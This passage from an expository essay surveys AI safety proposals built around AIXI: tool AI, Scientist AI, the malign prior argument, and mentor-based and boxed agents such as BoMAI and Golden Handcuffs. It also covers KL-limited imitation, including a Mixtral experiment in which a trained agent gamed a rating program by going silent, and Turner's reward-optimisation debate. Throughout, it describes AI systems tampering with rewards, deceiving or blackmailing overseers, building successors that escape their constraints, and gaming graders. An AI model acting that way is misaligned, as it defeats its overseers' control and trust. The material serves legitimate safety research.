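Karnofsky thought this would work better than developing a theory of friendliness before anyone had a working AGI, because researchers could learn from experiments.

Yudkowsky replied that AIXI produces nothing readable for the printing routine to print. Its models are unlabelled programs, and its plans are "naked motor outputs". A policy is also far too long to read, because it lists an action for every history the agent might encounter. With only two possible percepts per cycle, a policy for ten cycles has 1,023 entries, and one for 100 cycles has about 10³⁰.

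A useful summary would have to translate the policy into human concepts and select the effects that matter. Yudkowsky suspected that this requires reasoning about what people will understand, which brings back the problem of choosing an objective, this time for the summary. He accepted that someone might build a superhuman planner whose thoughts people can read, but expected this to be hard in general and thought it impossible for AIXI.

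Another reader thought AIXI was easier to inspect than this. Its hypotheses are programs, so designers could examine the most likely ones and sample the futures they predict. If AIXI's inputs included all of Wikipedia, people could read its predictions of future articles to see what a policy would do. But a policy that falsified the articles could make a bad future look fine.

Karnofsky answered that ordinary software faces the same two problems and that developers regularly overcome them. Google Maps works from limited inputs, and a printout of its calculations would mean nothing to him, but its map lets him understand and check the route. Developers build a program, inspect it through an interface and improve it, usually without first proving it safe. He asked why AGI should be different.

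Yudkowsky said he had not meant to suggest that every design works like AIXI. He had only explained why AIXI could not do what Karnofsky wanted, and the general lesson he drew was to examine an equation much more closely before assuming it does what you want. He also doubted that Google Maps was a good guide to more complex systems. The winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings, combined 107 algorithms, and he thought people would struggle to explain why it made a particular recommendation. Karnofsky suspected that the entry's developers had good ways of finding out and had used them to improve it.

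They agreed that understandable software was worth having. Yudkowsky's plans included keeping parts of an AI readable to its programmers. He expected this requirement to cause perhaps 30 per cent of the total trouble and possibly make the plans fail.

Karnofsky's method works best when errors are easy to see and correct. But repeated adjustment can select for policies that merely look safe. Suppose only one candidate in a thousand is safe, and reviewers reject 99 per cent of the harmful ones. On average, about ten harmful policies will pass for every safe one. Better reviewers or better candidates would improve these odds, and a small-scale trial might reveal some of the harmful policies, but it cannot reliably expose a policy whose harm appears only at full scale.

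### Scientist AI

The most developed recent proposal for a system that only answers questions is Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues set out in 2025 as an alternative to general-purpose agents. Its two parts are a world model, which proposes causal theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer $Y$ to a question $X$.

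Their paper uses no equations, but its description amounts to

$$P(T\mid D)\;\propto\;2^{-\ell(T)}\,P(D\mid T),\qquad P(Y\mid X,D)=\sum_T P(T\mid D)\,P(Y\mid X,T).$$

The first formula weights each theory $T$ by its length $\ell(T)$ in bits and by how well it predicts the data $D$, much as the universal prior does. The second averages the theories' answers using those weights. Calculating the average exactly is infeasible, so a neural network would learn to approximate it.

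Describing how the world works can take much less information than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well requires a large neural network. AlphaGo became superhuman by training on games generated from the rules, and Bengio and colleagues want to train the inference machine similarly, on examples generated by the world model.

Averaging over theories is also meant to prevent overconfidence. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but one gives an action a 0.9 chance of causing harm and the other gives it no chance. A model trained in the ordinary way might adopt the second theory and predict no harm. If the theories are equally long, Scientist AI would estimate a 0.45 chance of harm. A longer theory would get less weight, so the estimate depends on the language used to write the theories, much as AIXI's behavior depends on the choice of reference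 machine. The paper acknowledges that choosing this language is an open problem.

The case for Scientist AI's safety starts from the claim that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goals of its own. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but its only actions would be to report probabilities, and its designers would try to prevent it from having goals. Its world model would determine one correct probability for every well-posed question. A perfectly trained system would have to report that probability, so it could not choose an answer for its effects. More computing power would bring the system closer to this ideal, whereas it might help a reward maximiser discover how to tamper with its reward.

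The bank example shows why the question has to specify who will see the answer. A forecast of a 0.98 chance of failure and a forecast of 0.08 would each be accurate if people read it. Bengio and colleagues would avoid this by asking about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence, where the correct answer is 0.1. A second copy of the system could also check whether publishing an answer would have an unacceptable effect, such as swinging an election, and withhold the answer if so.

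The training objective is easier to specify mainly because it doesn't mention human values. Designers can state exactly what it means to match a probability distribution, but they can't do the same for "a good outcome". People still have to make value judgments when they use the system. To protect against a dangerous agent, for example, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that each action the agent proposes will cause harm, and would block the action if that chance exceeded a set threshold. Someone has to choose the threshold and define harm. The paper suggests considering many interpretations of a safety rule and rejecting actions that are dangerous under any sufficiently plausible one. That would catch more mistakes, but it could also block many useful actions.

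The system also has to distinguish what is true from what people say. Its theories would treat "the bank is sound" as a possible hidden cause of the sentence "The bank is sound" in a newspaper, and would allow for mistaken or dishonest reporters. A concept would be easier to find in a theory written in words or formal logic than in one of AIXI's arbitrary programs. But if the data contain no mistakes by auditors, a variable labeled "the bank is sound" might actually track whether auditors approve of the bank. More computing power would not resolve this, because it is the same ambiguity between distal and proximal models.

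Several practical problems remain. Researchers have used these training methods only on short theories in particular fields, and nobody has shown that they work at the scale of the largest AI systems. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. The search can always miss a theory, so they suggest starting with every theory that human scientists have proposed. The system could also get the details of a theory slightly wrong. If its estimate of harm is uncertain, Bengio and colleagues would lower the threshold at which it blocks an action.

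People could understand the theories more easily than the answers. Bengio and colleagues expect many of the inference machine's answers to be hard to explain, just as a scientist who can state the laws of physics may be unable to explain an intuition about a particular experiment. They also admit that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent with a loop like the one Tallinn described. They would use the system to screen dangerous questions, but they say technical protection alone would not be enough.

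In the short term, Bengio and colleagues propose adapting an existing language model to estimate the risk of fulfilling a user's request. In the longer term, they aim to train a Scientist AI from scratch, which they expect to give stronger guarantees. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to pursue the work.

### Hypotheses that contain agents

These proposals treat prediction as safer than action. Christiano has argued that even a pure predictor could be manipulated if it relies on the universal prior, because some of the prior's hypotheses contain agents. This is often called the malign prior argument.

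The universal prior includes short programs that simulate entire universes. In some of these, intelligent beings might evolve and take control of large parts of their universe. They could work out that predictors elsewhere give more weight to shorter programs, and decide to influence those predictors' outputs. They would write a sequence of numbers in some easily described place in their universe. The numbers would match all the data a predictor had received so far, then change when somebody asked the predictor an important question.

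The predictor's hypotheses include "simulate this universe and read the numbers in this place." The evidence can't rule this hypothesis out because it has never made a false prediction. It might correctly predict the weather for years and then predict that a sound bank will fail. One false prediction would eliminate it, but savers might already have ruined the bank by withdrawing their money.

The beings' influence depends on how long their program is compared with the honest hypothesis, which has to describe the laws of physics and locate the predictor's data within the universe. The beings can choose a simple place for their output and concentrate on predictors whose answers matter. If this made their program 20 bits shorter than the honest one, the predictor would assign it about a million times the probability, whereas a program 20 bits longer would have almost no influence.

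Wyeth discussed the argument using two imaginary civilisations: Predictoria, which makes predictions, and Adversaria, which might be simulating it. He objected that the simulation hypothesis makes Predictoria's account of the world more complicated than ordinary physics does, so Predictoria should give the hypothesis less weight unless it explains something that physics doesn't.

A commenter replied that the two hypotheses could be about equally long. Both civilisations might have the same laws of physics, and Adversaria and its computers could arise from those laws, so a program would not have to describe them separately. Adversaria might run a trillion copies of Predictoria, which together would far outweigh the original. It could also stop each copy soon after interfering with it and start a new one from Predictoria's latest state. Predictoria would then have reason to expect interference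 at any moment, even if it had never seen any.

A program has to specify a particular copy, and picking one out of a trillion takes about 40 bits. This reduces the program's weight by a factor of about a trillion, which cancels the advantage of having that many copies. The reply therefore depends on each copy being roughly as easy to locate as the real Predictoria, which is one planet in a large universe. Nobody has calculated the program lengths involved. Wyeth responded in a separate essay that he had changed his mind about Christiano's argument.

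Practical predictors have some protection because they lack the computing power to simulate a universe. Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to favour theories that need little computation and to penalise any that use more than is needed to explain the data. A theory that includes a hidden civilisation with its own plans would be an extreme example of the kind it penalises. However, a very capable predictor might reason about the civilisation's likely behaviour without simulating it in detail. The argument is therefore most serious for an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power, and how far it applies to a real one depends on how that system approximates the prior.

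### What remains when a tool cannot act

A tool cannot move money, disable an off-switch or collect resources by itself. People can compare its plan with other advice, test part of the plan or reject it. If the tool doesn't score the effects of its reports, it also has no incentive to deceive its readers or protect its reward channel. These are substantial advantages over AIXI, and they don't require anyone to fully specify human values.

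The remaining risks depend largely on how the designers score the answers. Gwern warns that an oracle might steer its users towards easy but useless questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict. An oracle scored on a year of banking forecasts could gain by recommending that all the banks merge, since it would then have only one to predict. Scoring each answer separately would remove this incentive. But the designers would still have to prevent the oracle from giving self-fulfilling answers, and people could still misuse correct ones.

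A tool's objective is easiest to specify when a program can check the answer. One participant in the 2012 discussion suggested limiting an oracle to formally defined mathematical questions. The oracle can't make an invalid proof valid by influencing people. A computer can also check every step, even if the proof is too long for a person to follow.

No such check exists for a plan to protect a town's savings. The treasurer can reject an obviously harmful plan, but if the tool is useful because it plans better than she does, she may miss a subtle flaw. Yudkowsky wrote in 2012 that he had tried to work out exactly how much a person contributes by approving a machine's suggestion, and had not made much progress.

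## Variants of AIXI with proven limits on their behaviour

A mathematical proof about the planner could rule out some kinds of harm before the treasurer reads its plan, which is useful because she may miss a flaw. Cohen, Hutter and several co-authors have altered AIXI's definition and proved limits on what each altered agent would do. Most of these agents have a mentor, a trusted person or program that can choose actions in the agent's place. They need a mentor because a theorem limits how much an agent can safely learn by itself.

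### Why an agent cannot safely try everything

Researchers call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, it eventually does as well as any agent could from the same position. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that, with probability 1, such an agent will end up either destroyed or incapacitated. An incapacitated agent has permanently lost every recognisable opportunity to destroy itself, which for a machine in the real world would mean being nearly helpless.

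An agent that must do well in every computable environment has to keep trying every computable course of action. Suppose a robot pulls a lever ten times, gains nothing, and never pulls it again. Some computable environment matches everything the robot has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after the eleventh pull. The robot would do badly in that environment, so it has to pull the lever again, and the same argument applies after each further pull that gains nothing. If each pull has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving 500 pulls is less than 0.7 per cent.

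The proof applies to any event, so an asymptotically optimal agent would also eventually burn down its laboratory, for example, or lose every chance of doing so. The theorem assumes that the real environment doesn't offer near-maximum rewards forever, since an agent that had found such rewards could stop exploring. The result holds without this assumption for all the asymptotically optimal agents that researchers had designed by the time of the proof.

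AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, because it may stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always earns a reward of 0.5. Another earns 0 until an unknown date, which may never come, and 1 from then on. The agent tries the uncertain action early. After a failed attempt at step 100, it assigns probability 102/103 to the date never coming. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so it stops trying. This caution may keep the agent alive, but an agent with a bad prior can be just as cautious about something harmless.

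Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which hands exploration over to a mentor and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn a lot from the mentor's actions and their results. They prove that its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, while the probability of a handover falls to zero.

Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid in which each square had a 20 per cent chance of containing a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps and earned more reward than either the mentor or three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. However, Mentee is safe only while exploring. The rest of the time it maximises reward as AIXI does, so it could still misjudge a danger or tamper with its reward.

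### A sealed room and a short horizon

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, try to remove an agent's reasons for seeking power. Their agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards. BoMAI works in episodes of limited length and maximises only the reward for the current episode. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and BoMAI receives no reward for the remaining steps.

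BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave the room before the episode ends. By then, BoMAI has received all the reward it is trying to maximise, so power outside the room would come too late to be useful. The room is meant to make outside power worthless to BoMAI, whereas a short horizon alone would only make it less valuable.

A 2021 sequel by Cohen and colleagues includes a design for the room. The operator sits in a glass box inside two nested concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum between the layers and a Faraday cage around the outermost box. The researchers think a nation or large company could afford to build it.

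The room is not enough on its own, because BoMAI acts on its beliefs. It might suspect that its reward is whatever number is stored in the computer's memory. It could then try to trick the operator into doing something after the episode that would change the number. Ordinary experience can't rule out this proximal model.

Cohen and colleagues therefore replace the universal prior with one that penalises memory use. Each of BoMAI's models is a program with limited memory during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. Other things being equal, its prior weight is

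$$w \propto \beta^{\,s},\qquad 0<\beta<1,$$

where $s$ measures the memory available during an episode. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a model that needs six extra units of memory starts with a millionth of the weight.

This favours models in which the outside world stands still during an episode, since a program can wait until the episode is over to calculate what happens outside. In the model with the altered memory, today's reward depends on events after the operator leaves, so the program would have to calculate those events before it could output the reward, which takes extra memory.

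Cohen and colleagues call a model "benign" if nothing BoMAI causes outside the room during an episode can affect the reward for that episode. They prove that if designers make $\beta$ small enough, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models can be as close to 1 as they like. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over for whole episodes less and less often.

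The safety theorem assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true model. To see whether such a claim is testable, the researchers took the smallest neural network that performed better than the median on each of ten simulated control tasks from a public leaderboard. Tasks with more variables generally needed wider networks, from 20 units for a task with two variables to 1,600 for one with 24, but another task with 24 variables needed only 400. The comparison also didn't test the effect of adding an outside world to the same task, which is what the assumption is about. The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

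The theorem also does not give a time by which BoMAI will be safe. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn early that opening the door ends its reward, before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. They acknowledge that this argument is informal.

Even with a benign model, BoMAI is rewarded for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. It also has no incentive to consider what happens when the operator follows its advice in the outside world. The researchers think people could find errors by asking BoMAI in later episodes to argue against its earlier proposals. They also consider blackmail, in which BoMAI threatens to cause a disaster outside unless it gets a high reward. They don't think this is extremely dangerous, because BoMAI would need the operator to carry out the threat, and the operator could do nothing.

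### Pessimism with a mentor

BoMAI is safe only if it has no reason to affect the outside world, so it is unsuitable for tasks that require acting there. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can act in the outside world and plan over a long horizon. The agent evaluates each plan by the worst result it considers plausible.

The agent lists its models of the world from most to least probable, and stops as soon as the total probability on the list passes a set level, such as 95 per cent. From this shortlist $\mathcal M$, it calculates

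$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal M} V_\nu^\pi ,$$

where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected discounted reward from following policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is true. Suppose four models have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. A familiar plan is worth 0.7 in all of them. A novel plan is worth 0 in the model with probability 0.08 and 1 in the other three. AIXI would choose the novel plan, which has an expected value of 0.92. So would an agent with a level of 85 per cent, because its shortlist contains only the two most probable models. At 95 per cent, the shortlist also includes the model in which the novel plan fails, so the agent chooses the familiar plan.

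An agent this cautious might never discover anything better than what it already does. So at each step, it picks one model of the world and one model of its mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get. The mentor acts if that amount is more than the agent's own worst-case value plus a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is 0.

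Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that, for any event in a chosen complexity class, designers can make the agent pessimistic enough that, with probability as close to 1 as they like, it will never cause the event unless the mentor has already done so. They call this result the Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem.

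This works because the agent can't rule out that something new will end badly. One of its models might match the real world exactly until somebody cuts the power to the laboratory, then predict no reward forever. Until someone does, no observation counts against this model. If the event is simple to describe, the model is almost as simple as the true one, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent has it on its shortlist. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior relies on a similar belief, but here the belief makes the agent leave new actions to its mentor.

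The designers don't have to define the event or even think of it, but they have to decide how complex an event they want to guard against. The theorem also assumes that the agent's models include the true environment, that the mentor policies it considers include the mentor's real one, and that real rewards never fall below some small positive amount.

The guarantee covers only unprecedented events. If the mentor once disables an alarm to stop a false alert, the guarantee no longer covers the agent disabling it for a worse reason. Cohen and Hutter have no fast way to run the agent, and extreme pessimism can be impractical even in simple settings. They cite a 2003 study by Gaskett, which found that an agent maximising its worst possible return did more harm than good.

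### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, by Aram Ebtekar and Cohen, proves a similar guarantee for an agent that maximises its ordinary expected reward most of the time. Its real rewards are always between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$. If a greenhouse machine were used to rewards near 1, an untested boiler setting could raise its reward only slightly but, as far as it knew, could lower it to $-L$.

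Let $q$ be the probability that a plan leads to a reward of $-L$ forever. If the plan earns 1 otherwise, its value is

$$(1-q)\times 1+q\times(-L)=1-(L+1)q .$$

When the value of the agent's best plan falls to −1 or below, a mentor chooses the next action. With $L=99$, this happens once $q$ reaches 2 per cent. The agent starts to prefer familiar plans at much lower risks. It chooses a safe plan worth 0.9 over a novel plan that would otherwise earn 1 once the novel plan's risk exceeds 0.1 per cent. If the worst imaginable reward were 0, the agent would tolerate a risk of up to 10 per cent.

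| Penalty $L$ | Risk at which a mentor takes over | Risk at which a safe plan worth 0.9 is better |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20% | 1% |
| 99 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 999 | 0.2% | 0.01% |

Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them. At step $t$, a random handover begins with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and lasts for a period that grows slowly with $t$. The share of time that mentors are in control falls towards zero, but slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is about 70 per cent around the millionth step, when a handover lasts about 230 steps, and about 4 per cent around the trillionth step.

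Ebtekar and Cohen prove a limit on the agent's regret, which is how far it falls short of its best mentor. The number of steps, among the first $T$, at which the agent does noticeably worse than that mentor grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$ for any $\varepsilon > 0$. If $T$ grows a thousandfold, $T^{2/3}$ grows only a hundredfold, so these steps become a shrinking share of the total.

The guarantee may take a long time to become useful. The detailed bound limits the sum of the squared shortfalls, which can't exceed $T$ anyway. One term in the bound is $6(L+1)^2T^{2/3}$, and with $L=99$ that term exceeds $T$ until about $2\times10^{14}$ steps. The agent might learn much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

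The safety result again concerns simple events without a precedent. If $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event $E$, then the agent will never cause $E$ before a mentor does, provided that

$$L\ \ge\ 2^{K(E)+C}.$$

$C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the event. The universal prior contains programs that match all past experience and then give a reward of $-L$ forever once $E$ occurs. These programs are short if $E$ is simple, and they matter even at low probability if $L$ is large. If something else causes $E$, the agent's expected value falls below −1 and a mentor takes over at once.

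Each extra bit in the description of $E$ doubles the penalty the designers need. Even if $C$ were 0, an event that took 20 bits to describe would need an $L$ of about a million, and one that took 100 bits would need about $10^{30}$. With $L$ at a million, the agent would hand over whenever its best plan had a two-in-a-million chance of the penalty. A program that recognises human extinction from a camera feed would surely take far more than 100 bits. But the guarantee covers every simple event, so it could still prevent a complicated catastrophe if causing it required the agent to do something simple and unprecedented along the way.

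The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad. Even reaching a step with a simple number, such as the billionth, counts as a simple event, so a large enough $L$ would make the agent hand over control for that reason alone. More seriously, Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent may never reach results that require abilities the mentors lack. They suggest using more powerful or adventurous mentors, if formal methods can show that those mentors are safe.

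The paper lists several other limitations. The agent is incomputable, and only experiments can show whether some value of $L$ makes a practical version both safe and useful. The mentors have to avoid disaster even when they take over in a situation that another policy created. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

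Compared with the pessimistic agent of 2020, this design has a simpler rule for asking for help and can learn from several mentors. Its safety bound also doesn't get weaker in a more complex environment. Both designs weaken the argument that an agent will tamper with its reward, because an agent that leaves new actions to a mentor won't experiment by holding a piece of paper in front of its camera.

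### Imitating people

A designer could also drop reward and build a machine that predicts what a person would do next and then does it. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that even a very advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. Most of the opposing arguments it addresses involve a process inside the imitator taking over its behaviour for that process's own ends, as the hidden civilisation does in the malign prior argument. Cohen and Hutter consider these scenarios implausible. An accurate imitator has no reward to protect, but it also can't do much better than the people it copies.

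Developers often want something in between. They start with an imitator, train it to earn more reward, and penalise it for moving too far from the original. They usually measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a single choice is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)} .$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the trained agent takes action $a$, and $\beta(a)$ is now the probability that the imitator takes it. If the agent always takes an action that the imitator would take one time in 22,000, the divergence is about 10 nats. If the imitator would never take the action, the divergence is infinite.

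If $\beta$ were a trusted person's exact policy, a limit on this divergence would therefore prevent the agent from doing anything that person would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this protection can fail when $\beta$ is only a learned imitation of the person. Suppose the person would never press a certain button, but the imitator has too little data to rule this out and assigns it a 1 per cent chance. An agent that presses the button 1 per cent of the time then has zero divergence from the imitator, even though its divergence from the person is infinite.

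The problem is worse if the imitator uses a universal prior. For every hypothesis about how the person behaves, there is another in which the person behaves the same way until some unprecedented event, then starts to maximise the agent's reward. The second hypothesis takes a few more bits to describe, say $\Delta$. Until the event happens, both hypotheses fit the data equally well, so the imitator gives the switch a probability of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$. The agent can wait for the event and then switch to maximising its reward.

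This uses at most about $\Delta \ln 2$ nats of the limit in total, however long the agent goes on maximising reward afterwards. If $\Delta$ is 30 bits, that is about 21 nats. Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which holds however safely the person behaved. It shows that the limit may allow a dangerous policy, but not that every agent within the limit is dangerous.

More data about the person would help very little. The imitator could learn that the person stayed the same through all past events, but new simple events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous training datasets.

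Total variation, another measure of distance, works even worse. Under a limit of 0.01, even an agent with a perfect model of the person could have a 1 per cent chance of attempting a takeover that no person would attempt.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument with Mixtral, a language model that predicts text. One copy played a student, and a trained agent played a teacher. The agent earned reward when another program rated the student's replies as positive. It had a budget of either 10 or 20 nats for diverging from Mixtral over a whole conversation.

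With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the rating program scored as neutral, at 0.5. The teacher used most of its nats at the start, because Mixtral readily continued a silence once it had begun. The 10-nat agent moved in the same direction with less success. Another language model compared the conversations and preferred untrained Mixtral's teaching to the 20-nat agent's about 89 per cent of the time.

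The researchers doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly ignore a student like this, so 10 nats of divergence from Mixtral probably corresponded to more than 10 from real people. Longer conversations didn't reduce the share of silent replies, even though the same total limit on divergence applied to more words. The experiment supports the claim that training can amplify a simple behaviour to which the imitator assigns some probability. The theoretical argument also depends on the best ways to earn reward being generally simple, which the experiment doesn't show. The silent replies were useless and rude, but they were not an attempt to gain power.

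Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator, based on earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda. It considers several plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one hypothesis gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator takes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.3. The remaining 0.1 is the probability that it asks for help.

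If the true hypothesis is on the list, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A limit on how far an agent diverges from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person, so an agent within the limit can't do anything the person would never do. The probability that the imitator asks for help also shrinks fast enough that the sum of its cubes over all time is finite.

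Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. A group of neural networks could replace the list of hypotheses, but the researchers are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might omit an important hypothesis. They also expect any limit of this kind to restrict what a superhuman agent could achieve.

### What the designers still have to specify

None of these designs requires a complete statement of human values. Each replaces it with something that designers may find easier to provide.

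| Design | What the designers must supply | What the proof leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed agent | A secure room, a mentor, a reward for each episode and a strong enough memory penalty | The period before its models become benign, and what people do with its answers |
| Pessimistic agent | A reward, a safe mentor and a level of pessimism | Events that have a precedent or are too complex |
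| Golden Handcuffs | A reward, safe mentors and a large enough penalty | Complex events, and successors without the handcuffs |
| Agent close to a cautious imitator | A reward, trusted people to copy and a limit on divergence | Harmful things those people sometimes do |

The reward can still be wrong in each design. Suppose a pessimistic agent runs a greenhouse and gets its reward from the thermometer reading. It would not be the first to put the thermometer in a water bath, but if a gardener had once done so to test the sensor, the agent might copy the gardener.

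Mentors are easier to specify than values because they only have to behave safely, without defining a catastrophe or recognising a dangerous plan that somebody else proposes. A pilot, for example, can avoid crashing without listing every way to crash. This is an advantage over asking a person to approve each plan from a machine that plans better than they do.

The designers have to trust the mentors a great deal. Under Golden Handcuffs, random handovers become rarer but never stop. A mentor with the same small chance of a fatal mistake at every handover would therefore eventually make one, much as an agent that tries everything eventually destroys itself. Replacing the mentor's judgement with a rule would require the designers to define what counts as fatal, which they were trying to avoid.

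Safety also limits the agent most where greater capability would be most useful. If no mentor would give a patient an untested drug, an agent that respects precedent won't do it either, even if the drug would cure the disease. A bolder mentor might try the drug, but would also be more likely to set a dangerous precedent.

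## Whether conclusions about AIXI apply to trained systems

AIXI and its cautious variants pursue reward because their designers defined them to do so. Developers of large AI systems instead train a neural network, usually first to predict text and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a person or program scores the network's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Conclusions about AIXI apply to these networks only if training makes them behave enough like AIXI.

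### The convergence claim

AIXI Labs believes that reinforcement-learning agents with long horizons, which keep learning as they work, "converge towards some version of AIXI as they become increasingly powerful". The group says this claim needs more rigour, and it is unsure how closely such agents would come to resemble AIXI or by what route. It does not know how to model an agent that reasons about itself while it improves, or how limits on computing power and network size affect the preference for simple hypotheses. It has also not settled which version of AIXI the agents would approach, because it leaves open how best to turn the universal prior into probabilities that sum to 1 and whether some equally computable predictor would be better than Solomonoff's.

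Wyeth provisionally holds the weaker position that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to contain the problems of aligning a superintelligence. This could be true even if no trained system ever resembled AIXI.

The convergence claim also does not follow from AIXI having the highest score on Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that a system's score on this measure can rise continuously with more computation and data, given the right algorithms. But two agents with nearly the same score can behave very differently. Suppose environments where tampering increases reward contribute 1 per cent of AIXI's score. An agent that never tampered but matched AIXI in all other environments would still get at least 99 per cent of AIXI's score.

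Wyeth argues for using AIXI because it is structurally similar to modern AI systems, which also rely on learning and search. A language model trained on text gives probabilities for what comes next, as Solomonoff's predictor does, and nobody can fully read how it arrives at them. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* adds that large neural networks are biased towards simplicity, and treats AIXI as an idealisation of that bias. The later stage of training also uses rewards, as AIXI does. Wyeth thinks AI systems are improving themselves mainly by speeding up software engineering, not by rewriting their own code as they run. He therefore gives less weight to AIXI's inability to represent its own computation.

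AIXI also differs from trained systems in that it works out a plan from its predictions, whereas reinforcement learning trains a network's behaviour directly and need not produce a plan that anyone can inspect. Wyeth accepts this difference. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) narrows the gap by proving that an agent can become asymptotically optimal without an explicit model of the world. But it notes that the theory assumes a perfect learner, and so sets aside problems such as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

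Wyeth and Hutter concede in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that developers now train the most advanced systems mainly to predict the next piece of text, although reinforcement learning still matters. Developers also often freeze a system's weights before releasing it. Marklund and colleagues point out that a frozen system does not explicitly optimise an objective but may behave as if it did, and they leave open the question of when such systems are safe.

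The convergence claim is about systems that keep learning while in use. Wyeth expects developers to want such systems for tasks that last weeks. A system like this would probably receive many reward-based updates during a task, and could infer from them how well it was doing. Developers might also show it the rewards directly to help steer it. Its situation would then be much closer to AIXI's.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

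Even a system that receives rewards throughout its life might pursue something other than reward. The best-known version of this objection comes from Alex Turner, lead author on the power-seeking theorems. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably leave a task unfinished and get the reward rather than finish the task and get none. Turner argues that reinforcement learning will not generally produce such an agent.

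He later limited the argument to a family of training methods called policy-gradient methods. In their simplest form, the change to a network's weights $\theta$ after an attempt is

$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$ is the probability that the network takes action $a$ after history $h$, and $R$ is the reward. A high reward makes the action more likely next time, but $R$ only sets the size of the change and need not appear in $h$. The network may therefore never observe its reward, whereas AIXI receives its reward as part of every percept.

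Turner imagines a robot that people reward for putting rubbish in a bin. When the reward arrives, the robot is probably processing what is in front of it, so training strengthens its routines for recognising and picking up rubbish. Later, it works out that a button delivers the reward. Pressing the button would train it to press more and tidy less, so a robot that had come to value tidiness would have a reason to leave the button alone. Turner quotes Quintin Pope, who thought the robot would probably still want control of the button, to stop anyone from changing its values. Turner's argument therefore removes one motive for seizing the reward channel, but the ordinary incentive to seek power remains.

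Turner argues that agents need not pursue reward just because training selects for those that get a lot of it. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet people mostly pursue other things. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a game is the only red object, for example, training selects equally for reaching red objects. The theorems that guarantee a reward-maximising policy don't show that real agents will pursue reward either, because they require the agent to try everything. Turner points out that a real agent would soon kill itself this way. Cohen, Catt and Hutter had proved a similar result for asymptotically optimal agents.

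He agrees that AIXI would kill people and tamper with its reward, unless its designers gave it something like a constant reward. But he knows of no reason to think that AIXI is the limit of any real system trained by reinforcement learning.

A simplified calculation helps locate the disagreement. Suppose 95 per cent of a model's attempts begin with thoughts about the task and 5 per cent with thoughts about the grader. If both kinds succeed equally often, training strengthens them equally and their shares stay the same. Now suppose that some tests are flawed, so that attempts beginning with the grader succeed 60 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. If each round of training multiplies each kind's share by its success rate and then rescales, attempts beginning with the grader become the majority after 17 rounds. The outcome depends on whether thoughts about the grader occur early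 in training, and on how often they lead to higher reward than thoughts about the task.

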